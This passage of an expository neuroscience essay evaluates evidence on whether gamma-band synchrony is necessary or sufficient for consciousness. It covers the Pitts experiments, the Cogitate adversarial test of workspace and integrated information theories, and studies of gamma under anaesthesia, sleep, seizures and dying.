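Only the increases in phase 3 were statistically significant. Gamma did not change when half the participants became aware of the squares, but it rose sharply when the squares became relevant to the task.

The EEG was sensitive enough to detect other differences. According to Shafto and Pitts (2015), the brain had begun to process the shapes by about 180 milliseconds, even in people who did not notice them. By about 300 milliseconds, a further negative wave had appeared in people who noticed them, whether or not the shapes mattered to the task. This wave is a better candidate correlate of seeing than gamma, though it might reflect attention to the shapes instead.

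Eye movements probably do not explain the gamma activity in phase 3. This activity had a narrower frequency range than the microsaccade signal and came later. It appeared only over the back of the head and was absent from electrodes near the eyes.

In phase 2 the participants were attending to the ring, so they may have seen the squares only faintly or only on some trials. Pitts and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without the ring. Twenty people saw rectangles made of lines on some trials and patches of red lines on others, all in the same part of the screen. They judged the rectangles in one half of the experiment and the red patches in the other.

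Rectangles produced 0.15 microvolts more gamma than random lines when they were relevant to the task, and 0.05 microvolts more when they were irrelevant. The smaller difference was still statistically significant, so Pitts and colleagues overstate their result when they describe gamma as absent for irrelevant shapes. They base that description on the response to the rectangles alone, which did not differ reliably from zero. Their results show that most of this gamma depends on the task, but a small part may accompany seeing a shape or paying slight attention to it.

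In a third experiment, 20 people looked for a particular shape, such as a vertical ellipse, among other ellipses and rectangles. Every shape produced about the same amount of gamma, however closely it resembled the target. But the P3, a slow positive EEG wave that some researchers also regard as a sign of awareness, was largest for the target and smaller for less similar shapes. Pitts and colleagues suggest that gamma reflects holding relevant visual information in working memory and that the P3 reflects using that information for the task.

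This interpretation is closer to Crick and Koch's 1990 theory than the paper's title implies. They proposed that gamma puts an attended object into working memory, and that people might have a more fleeting awareness of everything else. The squares in phase 2 could be a case of this fleeting awareness without gamma. If so, people can see a shape without gamma and need it only to keep the shape in mind.

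The experiments do little to challenge Melloni's result, because Pitts and colleagues measured the strength of gamma at each electrode and its timing relative to the stimulus, not synchrony between electrodes. Long-distance synchrony might still distinguish seen words from unseen ones when participants don't have to remember them. To test this, researchers could flash the same masked words while participants did an unrelated task, and ask only afterwards which words they had noticed.

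## A preregistered test of sustained gamma synchrony during conscious vision

Michael Pitts's experiments with hidden shapes and Lucia Melloni's with masked words had suggested quite different roles for gamma. The two later led a much larger study with Liad Mudrik. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the group, called the Cogitate Consortium. Supporters of the two rival theories agreed in advance on the experiment, what each theory predicted and which results would count as a failure. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Koch took part as a supporter of integrated information theory, and the results supported his decision to concede his bet with Chalmers.

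### Where each theory expects synchrony

Supporters of integrated information theory start from properties they think every experience has, such as unity, and ask what a physical system would need to have them. According to the theory, an experience is the pattern of causes and effects within such a system. The more this pattern exceeds what the system's separate parts could produce, the more integrated information the system has and the more conscious it is.

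Global neuronal workspace theory holds that specialised circuits process most information unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when a network linking the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and higher sensory areas suddenly amplifies it and makes it available across the brain, an event supporters call ignition.

Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, set out what each theory implies for someone looking at a face. Neurons in a face-selective area respond to the face as a whole, while neurons in V1 and V2 respond to its contours at particular places. According to integrated information theory, these neurons must be causally bound for the person to see a face with those contours. Its supporters expect causally bound neurons to share inputs and outputs, and therefore to synchronise,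 so gamma synchrony between the face area and V1/V2 should last as long as the person sees the face.

Workspace theory instead predicts brief gamma or beta synchrony between the face area and the prefrontal cortex. It should occur about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears, during ignition.

### Pictures that everyone could see

Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had MEG recordings and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes too slowly to show a gamma rhythm, so the test of gamma depended on the other two groups.

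Participants looked at single grey pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks they watched for one particular face and one particular object, and in others for a letter and a letter-like shape. Pictures from the two categories without a target were irrelevant to the task. The researchers tested synchrony mainly on irrelevant pictures shown for at least a second. Participants didn't have to respond to these pictures, so reporting was less likely to confound the results. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were aware of them.

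The researchers used about a third of the MEG data to refine their methods, registered the final analysis, and then applied it to the remaining 65 participants. They did not split the intracranial data this way because such recordings are rare.

### Phase and amplitude

The preregistered measure, pairwise phase consistency, shows whether two sites keep the same timing relation from trial to trial. On each trial, the researchers found the phase difference θ between the sites at a given moment and frequency. They then compared every pair of trials:

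PPC = (2 / N(N − 1)) Σ cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

Here N is the number of trials, and the sum covers each pair of trials j and k once. If the phase difference is 0 degrees on two trials and 90 degrees on a third, the three pairs give cosines of 1, 0 and 0, so the PPC is 0.33. Like the measure R used in many earlier studies, PPC is 1 when the phase difference is constant across trials and about 0 when it is random. Unlike R, it does not tend to be higher when there are fewer trials.

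Small variations in timing reduce phase consistency much more at high frequencies than at low ones. A shift of 6.25 milliseconds is a quarter of a cycle at 40 Hz but a sixteenth at 10 Hz. Ferrante and colleagues note that noise easily disturbs estimates of phase from large-scale recordings, so they added an exploratory measure of amplitude coupling, which indicates whether the strength of activity in a given frequency range rises and falls together at two sites.

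Two sites can show amplitude coupling without phase locking, or the reverse. If one site oscillates at 40 Hz and another at 45 Hz, and both rhythms strengthen at the same moments, their amplitudes are coupled but their phases drift apart. Two sites that both oscillate at 40 Hz with constant strength and a fixed lag are phase-locked, but their amplitudes don't vary and so can't be coupled. Binding by synchrony requires aligned spikes, which phase locking can reveal. Amplitude coupling is closer to what binding by rate enhancement predicts, especially at high frequencies, where amplitude mostly tracks how much the neurons fire.

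### What the recordings showed

The researchers looked for synchrony specific to what the person was seeing. For a face-selective site, they subtracted its synchrony with another area during object trials from its synchrony during face trials. These are the effects they found:

| Measure | With V1/V2 | With prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Phase, intracranial | Brief, 2–25 Hz | None in the predicted period |
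| Phase, MEG | Brief, 2–25 Hz, for face areas | Brief, 2–25 Hz, for face areas |
| Amplitude, intracranial | Brief, mainly gamma, mostly for object areas | Gamma, in the predicted period |
| Amplitude, MEG | Brief, below 25 Hz, for face areas | Brief, below 25 Hz, for face areas |

Phase synchrony was therefore neither sustained nor in the gamma range. The evoked response, which follows each picture at a nearly fixed delay, also explained most of the synchrony. If V1 always produces a slow wave soon after a face appears, and the face area always produces one 50 milliseconds later, the lag is the same on every trial even if neither area affects the other.

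A failure to find gamma synchrony could mean that there was none or that the test was too weak. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be with no effect and with an effect. A factor of 3 in favour of no effect means that the data are three times as probable if there is none. For someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, the phase results would have these consequences:

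| Phase synchrony tested | Bayes factor for no effect | Probability of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intracranial, with V1/V2 | 1.15 to 4.9 | 53% to 83% |
| Intracranial, with prefrontal cortex | 2.62 to 5.32 | 72% to 84% |
| MEG, gamma range | Above 3 | Above 75% |

By convention, Bayes factors between 3 and 10 are moderate evidence and larger ones are strong. The evidence against a gamma effect is therefore mostly moderate, and the low end of the intracranial range for V1/V2 is practically no evidence for or against one.

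In the intracranial recordings, high-gamma activity (70 to 150 Hz) did track how long the picture stayed on the screen at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain. A computer program could use the combined activity of electrodes in this region to distinguish faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy for roughly as long as the picture lasted. Firing therefore seems to have carried information about the picture for as long as it was shown, without detectable gamma phase synchrony.

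### How strong is the negative result?

Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of sustained synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory. But the intracranial evidence is limited. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and the V1/V2 amplitude analysis used data from four patients. MEG covered the visual cortex in everyone, but it cannot detect synchrony confined to small groups of neurons.

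In the study's supplement, the theory's supporters make this point about the electrodes. They add that the final analysis included electrodes that did not stay active the whole time the picture was shown, although the original plan had excluded them. Ferrante and colleagues report similar results under the original, stricter rule. This is only partly reassuring, because that rule leaves even fewer electrodes for detecting an effect.

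Another part of the reply concerns small eye movements, which became more frequent after the first half second. Each movement shifts the image slightly, so different neurons in V1 and V2 respond to the same part of the face. Synchrony might then continue among neurons the electrodes did not reach. This could explain why synchrony faded, but not why gamma phase synchrony was missing in the first half second.

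The supporters also suggest that the important synchrony may be slower than integrated information theory predicted. They point to the effect below 25 Hz, which lasted about 0.75 seconds. But that effect ended before the longer pictures disappeared, and it mostly reflected the evoked response. If they are right about the frequency, the theory no longer requires gamma synchrony.

Subtracting object trials from face trials would remove any gamma synchrony between two areas that was the same whatever a person saw, and more electrodes would not solve this problem. The study therefore tested whether synchrony depends on what a person sees, as both theories predicted, but not whether synchrony is present whenever a person sees something.

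The pictures may also have produced little gamma, as many pictures did in the recordings by Hermes and colleagues, and a phase estimate at a site without a rhythm is mostly noise. But if the rhythm was absent rather than undetected, that is a reason to doubt that awareness requires it.

Supporters of workspace theory can point to the amplitude results, which showed coupling between the face and object areas and the prefrontal cortex in the predicted period. But this analysis was exploratory, and the preregistered phase analysis did not support the theory. Their published reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, emphasises another finding, a brief ignition after a picture appears. It gives the predicted period as 200 to 800 milliseconds, wider than the 300 to 500 milliseconds in the preregistered test.

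### Does the result count against synchrony theory?

Ferrante and colleagues, citing Melloni and Singer's 2011 paper *The explanatory gap in neuroscience*, remark that "synchrony theory" does not share integrated information theory's prediction about connections between areas. According to Closer To Truth's summary *Singer and Melloni’s Large-Scale Synchrony*, which Melloni checked in 2025, a person becomes conscious of something through a brief burst of synchrony between distant areas, typically in the gamma range. In their theory, gamma updates what the person is conscious of and slower theta oscillations maintain it, so a lack of sustained gamma synchrony does not count against the theory.

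The prefrontal results are harder to reconcile with Singer and Melloni's theory. Like workspace theory, it predicts brief synchrony between distant areas, and the preregistered analysis found none in the gamma range. This does not refute the theory, because the theory does not require the prefrontal cortex in particular and the subtraction could have hidden synchrony common to faces and objects. But the remark about synchrony theory applies only to the prediction of sustained synchrony, not to this second negative result.

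Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that an adversarial test counts against a type of prediction rather than a single theory. The study therefore damages Crick and Koch's 1990 proposal only to the extent that they made the prediction it tested, and they mostly did not. In their proposal, synchrony only had to put an attended object into working memory, mainly when its combination of features was new. In the MEG version of the study, each of the 80 faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes appeared about 16 times, so none was new after its first few appearances.

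The study also had no condition in which people failed to see a picture, so it cannot show whether gamma synchrony is stronger with awareness than without it, or whether synchrony can occur without awareness. The 2023 protocol by Melloni and colleagues includes a second experiment that uses attention to make some stimuli invisible, which would allow a test of whether synchrony is stronger with awareness.

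The study bears only on the claim that synchrony is necessary for awareness. People were aware of the pictures for up to 1.5 seconds without detectable gamma phase synchrony specific to what they saw. This is moderate evidence against the idea that seeing a face requires continuous, face-specific gamma synchrony between the face area and V1/V2. It is only slight evidence against the 1990 proposal, which allowed the synchrony to be brief and also to link other areas, such as V4 and MT.

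### Recording from neurons in monkeys and mice

Another group plans to run a similar test in animals, where researchers can record the spikes of individual neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with two macaques and up to 20 mice. Fine probes will record from five brain areas at once, and the researchers expect each probe to pick up 50 to 200 neurons. The monkeys will see faces and objects for 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, while the mice will see striped patterns or hear tones.

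The researchers will measure whether neurons fire at a consistent phase of the local field potential, both within areas and between them. They will compare this consistency with its level before the stimulus, so they won't have to subtract results for one kind of picture from results for another. In monkeys, integrated information theory passes the test only if consistency rises both within the sensory areas and between higher and lower ones, from a quarter of a second after the picture appears until it disappears. The researchers aim for a Bayes factor of at least 10, which would be much stronger evidence than the human study obtained for phase synchrony.

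The monkey recordings will not fill the largest gap in the human data, because their "lower" sensory area is in the temporal lobe rather than V1 or V2. The mouse recordings will include the primary visual cortex, but the mouse data have to pass only the test within sensory areas. Phase consistency between areas could also arise merely because one area sends signals to the other, as Schneider and colleagues argued about coherence.

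The monkeys will also see some pictures for only 20 milliseconds, with or without a mask that makes them harder to see. This would allow researchers to compare visible and hidden pictures, which the human study could not do, but the planned connectivity tests concern the longer, clearly visible ones. The protocol appeared in February 2026 with pilot data from mice but no results on synchrony.

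## Gamma activity in anaesthesia, sleep, seizures and dying

The volunteers in the human experiments were awake. Studies of anaesthesia, sleep, seizures and dying can also compare conscious brains with presumably unconscious ones. Finding gamma synchrony without any experience would be evidence that it is not sufficient for consciousness, and finding experience without gamma synchrony would be evidence that it is not necessary.

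Gallotto and colleagues distinguish being conscious at all, which coma and anaesthesia take away, from being conscious of something in particular, such as a patch of blue. Crick and Koch were mainly explaining the second, in a brain that is otherwise working normally. A defender of their proposal can therefore accept that gamma synchrony occurs under anaesthesia and reasonably reply that some other condition for consciousness was missing. But then synchrony cannot be the whole difference between a conscious brain and an unconscious one.

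Unconsciousness is also hard to detect. Crick and Koch complained in 1990 that no reliable test existed for surgical patients. Anaesthetists usually give muscle relaxants, which stop a patient who is still awake from moving, and the EEG under anaesthesia often looks like that of a sleeping person. In rodents, researchers mostly rely on loss of the righting reflex, by which an animal laid on its back turns over. This loss is a convenient but indirect sign of unconsciousness.

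### The 40 Hz response to a click

When an awake person hears a sharp click, the averaged EEG shows four to six waves about 25 milliseconds apart. Crick and Koch cited a claim that this 40 Hz response disappears as people lose consciousness under anaesthesia, and called for more work on it. Gilles Plourde's group later found something similar in human experiments, which Reed, Plourde and colleagues summarise as showing that sounds evoke much less gamma activity when anaesthetics have made people unconscious.

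The theory predicts this result, but averaging cancels any gamma whose phase varies between trials, as with the induced gamma in Tallon-Baudry's experiment. An anaesthetic could therefore abolish the averaged response by making the timing of individual responses irregular, even if every click still produced a full-sized response.

Propofol, a common anaesthetic, disrupts the timing of gamma responses to visual stimuli in mice. In *Coherence of Visual-Evoked Gamma Oscillations Is Disrupted by Propofol*, Aggarwal, Brennan and colleagues (2019) showed flashes of green light to seven mice under equally strong doses of propofol and another anaesthetic, isoflurane. The brain's spontaneous activity looked similar under both drugs. Under isoflurane, each flash still reset the gamma rhythm to a consistent phase. Under propofol, responses varied more from trial to trial, which made the average response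 smaller and shorter. Because the mice were unconscious under both drugs, gamma that is consistently timed to a stimulus is not sufficient for seeing it, and the loss of that timing cannot be how every anaesthetic removes consciousness.

### Gamma that persists or grows

Vanderwolf (2000) questioned the link with consciousness because gamma waves can continue in anaesthetised animals. In some cases they grow stronger. In the visual cortex of awake rats, a flash sets off bursts of gamma about 200 milliseconds apart, which fade over the next second. As the dose of an anaesthetic gas rises, the bursts merge into more continuous activity. With halothane, this later activity became stronger between 31 and 50 Hz near the dose that abolishes the righting reflex. It diminished at about twice that dose, but the first 100 milliseconds of the response remained.

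Human visual gamma can also increase under sedation. When fifteen healthy volunteers looked at a grating, MEG recorded a gamma response 60 per cent larger under propofol sedation than when they were fully awake. This is evidence against using the strength of gamma to measure how aware people are. It does not show gamma without consciousness, because the volunteers were sedated but still conscious.

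The effect depends on the drug and the frequency. Most of the results below come from a review, *Medial Septum Modulates Consciousness and Psychosis-Related Behaviors Through Hippocampal Gamma Activity*:

| Anaesthetic | Species and brain region | Frequencies | Gamma power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevoflurane | Human temporal lobe | 30–150 Hz | Fell during loss of consciousness |
| Isoflurane | Rat hippocampus, frontal and visual cortex | 70–140 Hz | Fell at doses above 0.4 per cent |
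| Isoflurane | The same three regions | 30–50 Hz | No significant change |
| Ketamine | Mouse hippocampus | 30–100 Hz | Rose near the dose that abolishes the righting reflex |

Under isoflurane, high-gamma activity above 70 Hz fell, but the gamma rhythm at lower frequencies, including the 40 Hz rhythm of the original theory, hardly changed. The fall may mean only that anaesthetised neurons fire less. The review also cites experiments in which pentobarbital and diazepam lowered high-frequency gamma in the hippocampus at doses too small to sedate the animal, so a fall in gamma does not always mean a loss of consciousness.

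Ketamine is hard to interpret because people who have been under it often describe vivid, dreamlike experiences, and a mouse that no longer responds might be having some experience too. The evidence is stronger when another drug has already removed consciousness. *NMDA Receptor Hypofunction Leads to Generalized and Persistent Aberrant γ Oscillations* tested this in rats, some awake and others under sedatives or anaesthetics.

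The paper reports that ketamine and a related drug sharply raised gamma power in the cortex, thalamus and hippocampus in all these conditions. A drug can therefore produce strong gamma activity in an anaesthetised brain.

### Local strength and synchrony between areas

None of this contradicts Singer's later view that consciousness depends on how far synchrony extends rather than on how strong gamma is in one place. Two areas can each oscillate more strongly while the timing between them becomes random, so an anaesthetic could raise gamma power everywhere and still disrupt synchrony between areas.

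Imas, Ropella and colleagues (2005), in *Volatile anesthetics disrupt frontal-posterior recurrent information transfer at gamma frequencies in rat*, looked for such a breakdown. They implanted electrodes in the visual, parietal and frontal cortex of six rats and showed them flashes under increasing doses of halothane or isoflurane. They measured transfer entropy, which is how much one area's recent activity helps to predict another area's next activity, beyond what the second area's own past predicts.

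At doses that caused unconsciousness, transfer entropy in both directions rose at 30 Hz and fell at 50 Hz. The fall was larger for signals from the front of the brain to the back. Imas and colleagues take this as support for the idea that consciousness depends on exchanges between frontal and posterior areas. But 30 and 50 Hz both count as gamma, so the result supports a gamma theory only if there is an independent reason to expect the higher frequency to matter. Transfer entropy also measures how well activity in one area predicts activity in another, not whether the two areas fire in step.

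Guidera, Taylor and colleagues (2017) come closer to measuring synchrony in *Sevoflurane Induces Coherent Slow-Delta Oscillations in Rats*. A low dose of sevoflurane increased power between 12 and 40 Hz in the cortex and thalamus, as well as coherence between the prefrontal cortex and the thalamus. That coherence dropped abruptly when the rats stopped moving, which fits Llinás's theory that consciousness depends on loops between thalamus and cortex. However, much of the 12–40 Hz range lies below gamma, and the rats lost their righting reflex only at higher doses, when slow waves dominated the recordings.

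### Arousing an anaesthetised cortex

The cats that inspired Crick and Koch were anaesthetised, so they may have shown synchrony without awareness. That depends on how deeply the drugs had suppressed the cortex, and experimenters can partly reverse such suppression. In the 1940s, Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun stimulated the midbrain reticular formation of anaesthetised cats. Ahmed and Cash recount that small, fast waves replaced large, slow ones all over the cortex, as in an alert animal, and that after strong stimulation the change continued once the current had stopped.

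In a 1996 study by Munk and colleagues, the same kind of brainstem stimulation strengthened gamma synchrony in cats. Synchrony and arousal therefore rise together, which fits the view that synchrony is part of an aroused cortex's activity. This does not establish that synchrony restores awareness, because brainstem stimulation changes much else in the cortex and a paralysed cat cannot show whether it has begun to see.

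### Dreaming and deep sleep

Sleep has an advantage over anaesthesia because researchers can wake people and ask what they were experiencing. Most vivid dreams occur in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. Crick and Koch thought that a limited form of consciousness often occurs in REM sleep, but probably not in deep sleep. However, in 1990 they saw no experimental advantage in studying dreams.

Three years later, Llinás and Urs Ribary used MEG to record from five adults. They found strong, coherent 40 Hz activity in waking and in REM sleep, and much less in deep sleep. Sounds reset the rhythm when the participants were awake but not when they were dreaming. Llinás and Ribary inferred that the brain generates much the same state in dreaming as in waking, but that the outside world does not shape it during dreams. This pattern would be expected if gamma is linked to consciousness, although the sample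 was small.

Santiago Castro, Pablo Torterolo and colleagues (2013) placed electrodes inside the skulls of cats, over the frontal, parietal and occipital cortex. Gamma coherence between these regions was highest when the cats were alert, moderate in non-REM sleep and practically absent in REM sleep. If cats dream in REM sleep, they have experiences without long-distance gamma synchrony, which would be evidence that consciousness does not require it. The theory also predicts more synchrony in REM sleep than in non-REM sleep, the reverse of what was found. However, cats cannot report whether they dream, and the electrodes could have missed synchrony among small groups of neurons.

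Michel Le Van Quyen and colleagues (2010) also found gamma in deep sleep. They recorded from fine electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients and saw gamma bursts lasting several hundred milliseconds, timed to the slow waves. People woken from non-REM sleep sometimes report dreams, which weakens the bursts as evidence that gamma can occur without consciousness. A fair test would compare gamma before awakenings that produced a dream report with gamma before awakenings from the same stage that did not.

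### Too much synchrony

In a generalised seizure, large parts of the cortex discharge together and the person loses consciousness. Gallotto and colleagues note that gamma activity can persist or increase during seizures, and give this as one reason to doubt that gamma activity is sufficient for consciousness.

Supporters of binding by synchrony have a good answer, since their hypothesis requires neurons for different objects to fire at different times. In the example of the red square and the green circle, the two pairs of neurons fire half a cycle apart. If a seizure made all four neurons fire together at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, their timing could not bind either colour to a particular shape. On this hypothesis, excessive synchrony should destroy perception. Ahmed and Cash describe a similar contrast between deep sleep, when neurons fire very synchronously with slow waves, and alert waking,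 when more cells are active overall but smaller groups fire together.

Singer's later proposal distinguishes conscious processing by the extent, precision and stability of synchrony, but synchrony could also be extensive in a generalised seizure. The proposal therefore needs a further condition, that different groups of neurons fire with different timing. Unless researchers decide in advance how to measure this, they could dismiss any apparent counterexample as the wrong kind of synchrony.

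The frequency of the synchrony also matters. In an absence seizure, which makes a person stop responding for a few seconds, the typical rhythm is about 3 Hz, and even strong synchrony at that frequency does not test a theory about 40 Hz oscillations.

### Gamma surges in dying rats

Borjigin and colleagues (2013), in *Surge of neurophysiological coherence and connectivity in the dying brain*, reported a burst of synchronous gamma in rats within 30 seconds of cardiac arrest, before the EEG went flat. According to National Geographic's *In Dying Brains, Signs of Heightened Consciousness* (2013), the researchers anaesthetised nine rats and killed them with carbon dioxide or an injection that stopped the heart. Most brain waves weakened, but those between 25 and 55 Hz briefly grew stronger in all nine animals.

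The gamma was coherent across the brain, and high-frequency activity was higher than in waking rats. Borjigin and colleagues concluded that a dying brain can generate the neural correlates of heightened conscious processing, and suggested a link with the near-death experiences that some survivors of cardiac arrest describe. This reasoning depends on the assumption that gamma indicates consciousness, so the surge cannot also be evidence for that assumption.

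In a letter titled *Surge of neurophysiological activity in the dying brain*, Bruce Greyson, Edward Kelly and Ross Dunseath replied that nobody can establish what the rats experienced, if anything. They also objected to calling the brains "hyperaroused", because the activity after cardiac arrest was a tiny fraction of the total just before it. Both descriptions can be accurate, since slow waves make up most of the power in a normal EEG. Invented numbers show how:

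| | Gamma power | All other power | Gamma's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cardiac arrest | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| After, if gamma rises | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| After, if gamma falls | 1 | 4 | 20% |

In the second row, gamma power has risen by half while total power has fallen by 95 per cent. In the third, gamma power has halved, but its share of total power is ten times larger. An increase in "relative gamma" therefore does not mean that the brain produced more gamma.

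Greyson and colleagues also point out that all the rats showed the surge, whereas only 10 to 20 per cent of cardiac arrest survivors report a near-death experience. This objection is weaker, because survivors could have forgotten what they experienced. Their point that many near-death experiences happen without cardiac arrest is a stronger objection to the proposed link.

### Dying patients

The third row of the table resembles the recording from an 87-year-old man whose heart stopped during continuous EEG monitoring. Vicente and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain*, report that absolute gamma power surged after activity in both hemispheres had been suppressed. It fell markedly after cardiac arrest, but gamma's share of the remaining power stayed high. *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience* notes that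 the surge came in the 30 seconds before the arrest, whereas in the rats it came afterwards. The man also had a brain injury and had been having seizures, so his recording is a poor guide to dying in general.

Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2023), in *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations in the dying human brain*, examined scalp EEG from four comatose patients before and after doctors withdrew their ventilators. Three had the lowest score on the standard coma scale, and the fourth scored one point higher. In two of the four, gamma power rose within seconds of the withdrawal, while the heart was still beating. The increase ranged from 2-fold to 391-fold across four frontal and central sites.

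Gamma coherence in these two patients also increased where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, a region that some researchers consider critical for consciousness. Coherence between that region and the prefrontal cortex increased too, mostly between opposite hemispheres. But the prefrontal sites with the largest rise in power had very little gamma coherence with other areas, which is another reason not to treat strong gamma as a sign of widespread synchrony.

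Muscle activity and movement explain part of the rise in power but probably not all of it. Xu and colleagues found that movement during removal of the breathing tube had inflated the increase in one patient. In the other, they identified muscle signals at two frontal electrodes. Removing these reduced the surge but left the increase in posterior coherence unchanged. Passive spread of a signal through the head is also unlikely to explain the long-distance result, because it should link nearby electrodes more strongly than those on opposite sides.

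Seizures are harder to exclude. Both patients with a surge had a history of seizures, and the other two did not. A specialist found no seizure activity in the patients' last hours, but scalp electrodes can miss a seizure in a small or deep area. Lack of oxygen might also upset the balance of excitation and inhibition and produce gamma as a symptom of damage.

Even a clean recording would not show whether these patients experienced anything, because none of them survived to report it. Xu and colleagues contrast their data with a study of sleepers, in which high-frequency activity at the back of the cortex predicted what people said they had dreamt. They accept that the surge in their patients could be pathological or a by-product of dying. Reports from survivors of cardiac arrest cannot replace the missing ones. Live Science's *Surges of activity in the dying human brain could hint at fleeting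 consciousness* points out that survivors' brains, unlike those of people who die, do not permanently lose function.

*The dying-moment dream hypothesis* (2026) extends the interpretation beyond the evidence. It proposes that the brain's last activity could amount to a final dream, and cites the surges in rats and patients as support. The comparison with dreaming can reasonably suggest hypotheses, but people can wake from a dream and describe it, which the dying patients could not do.
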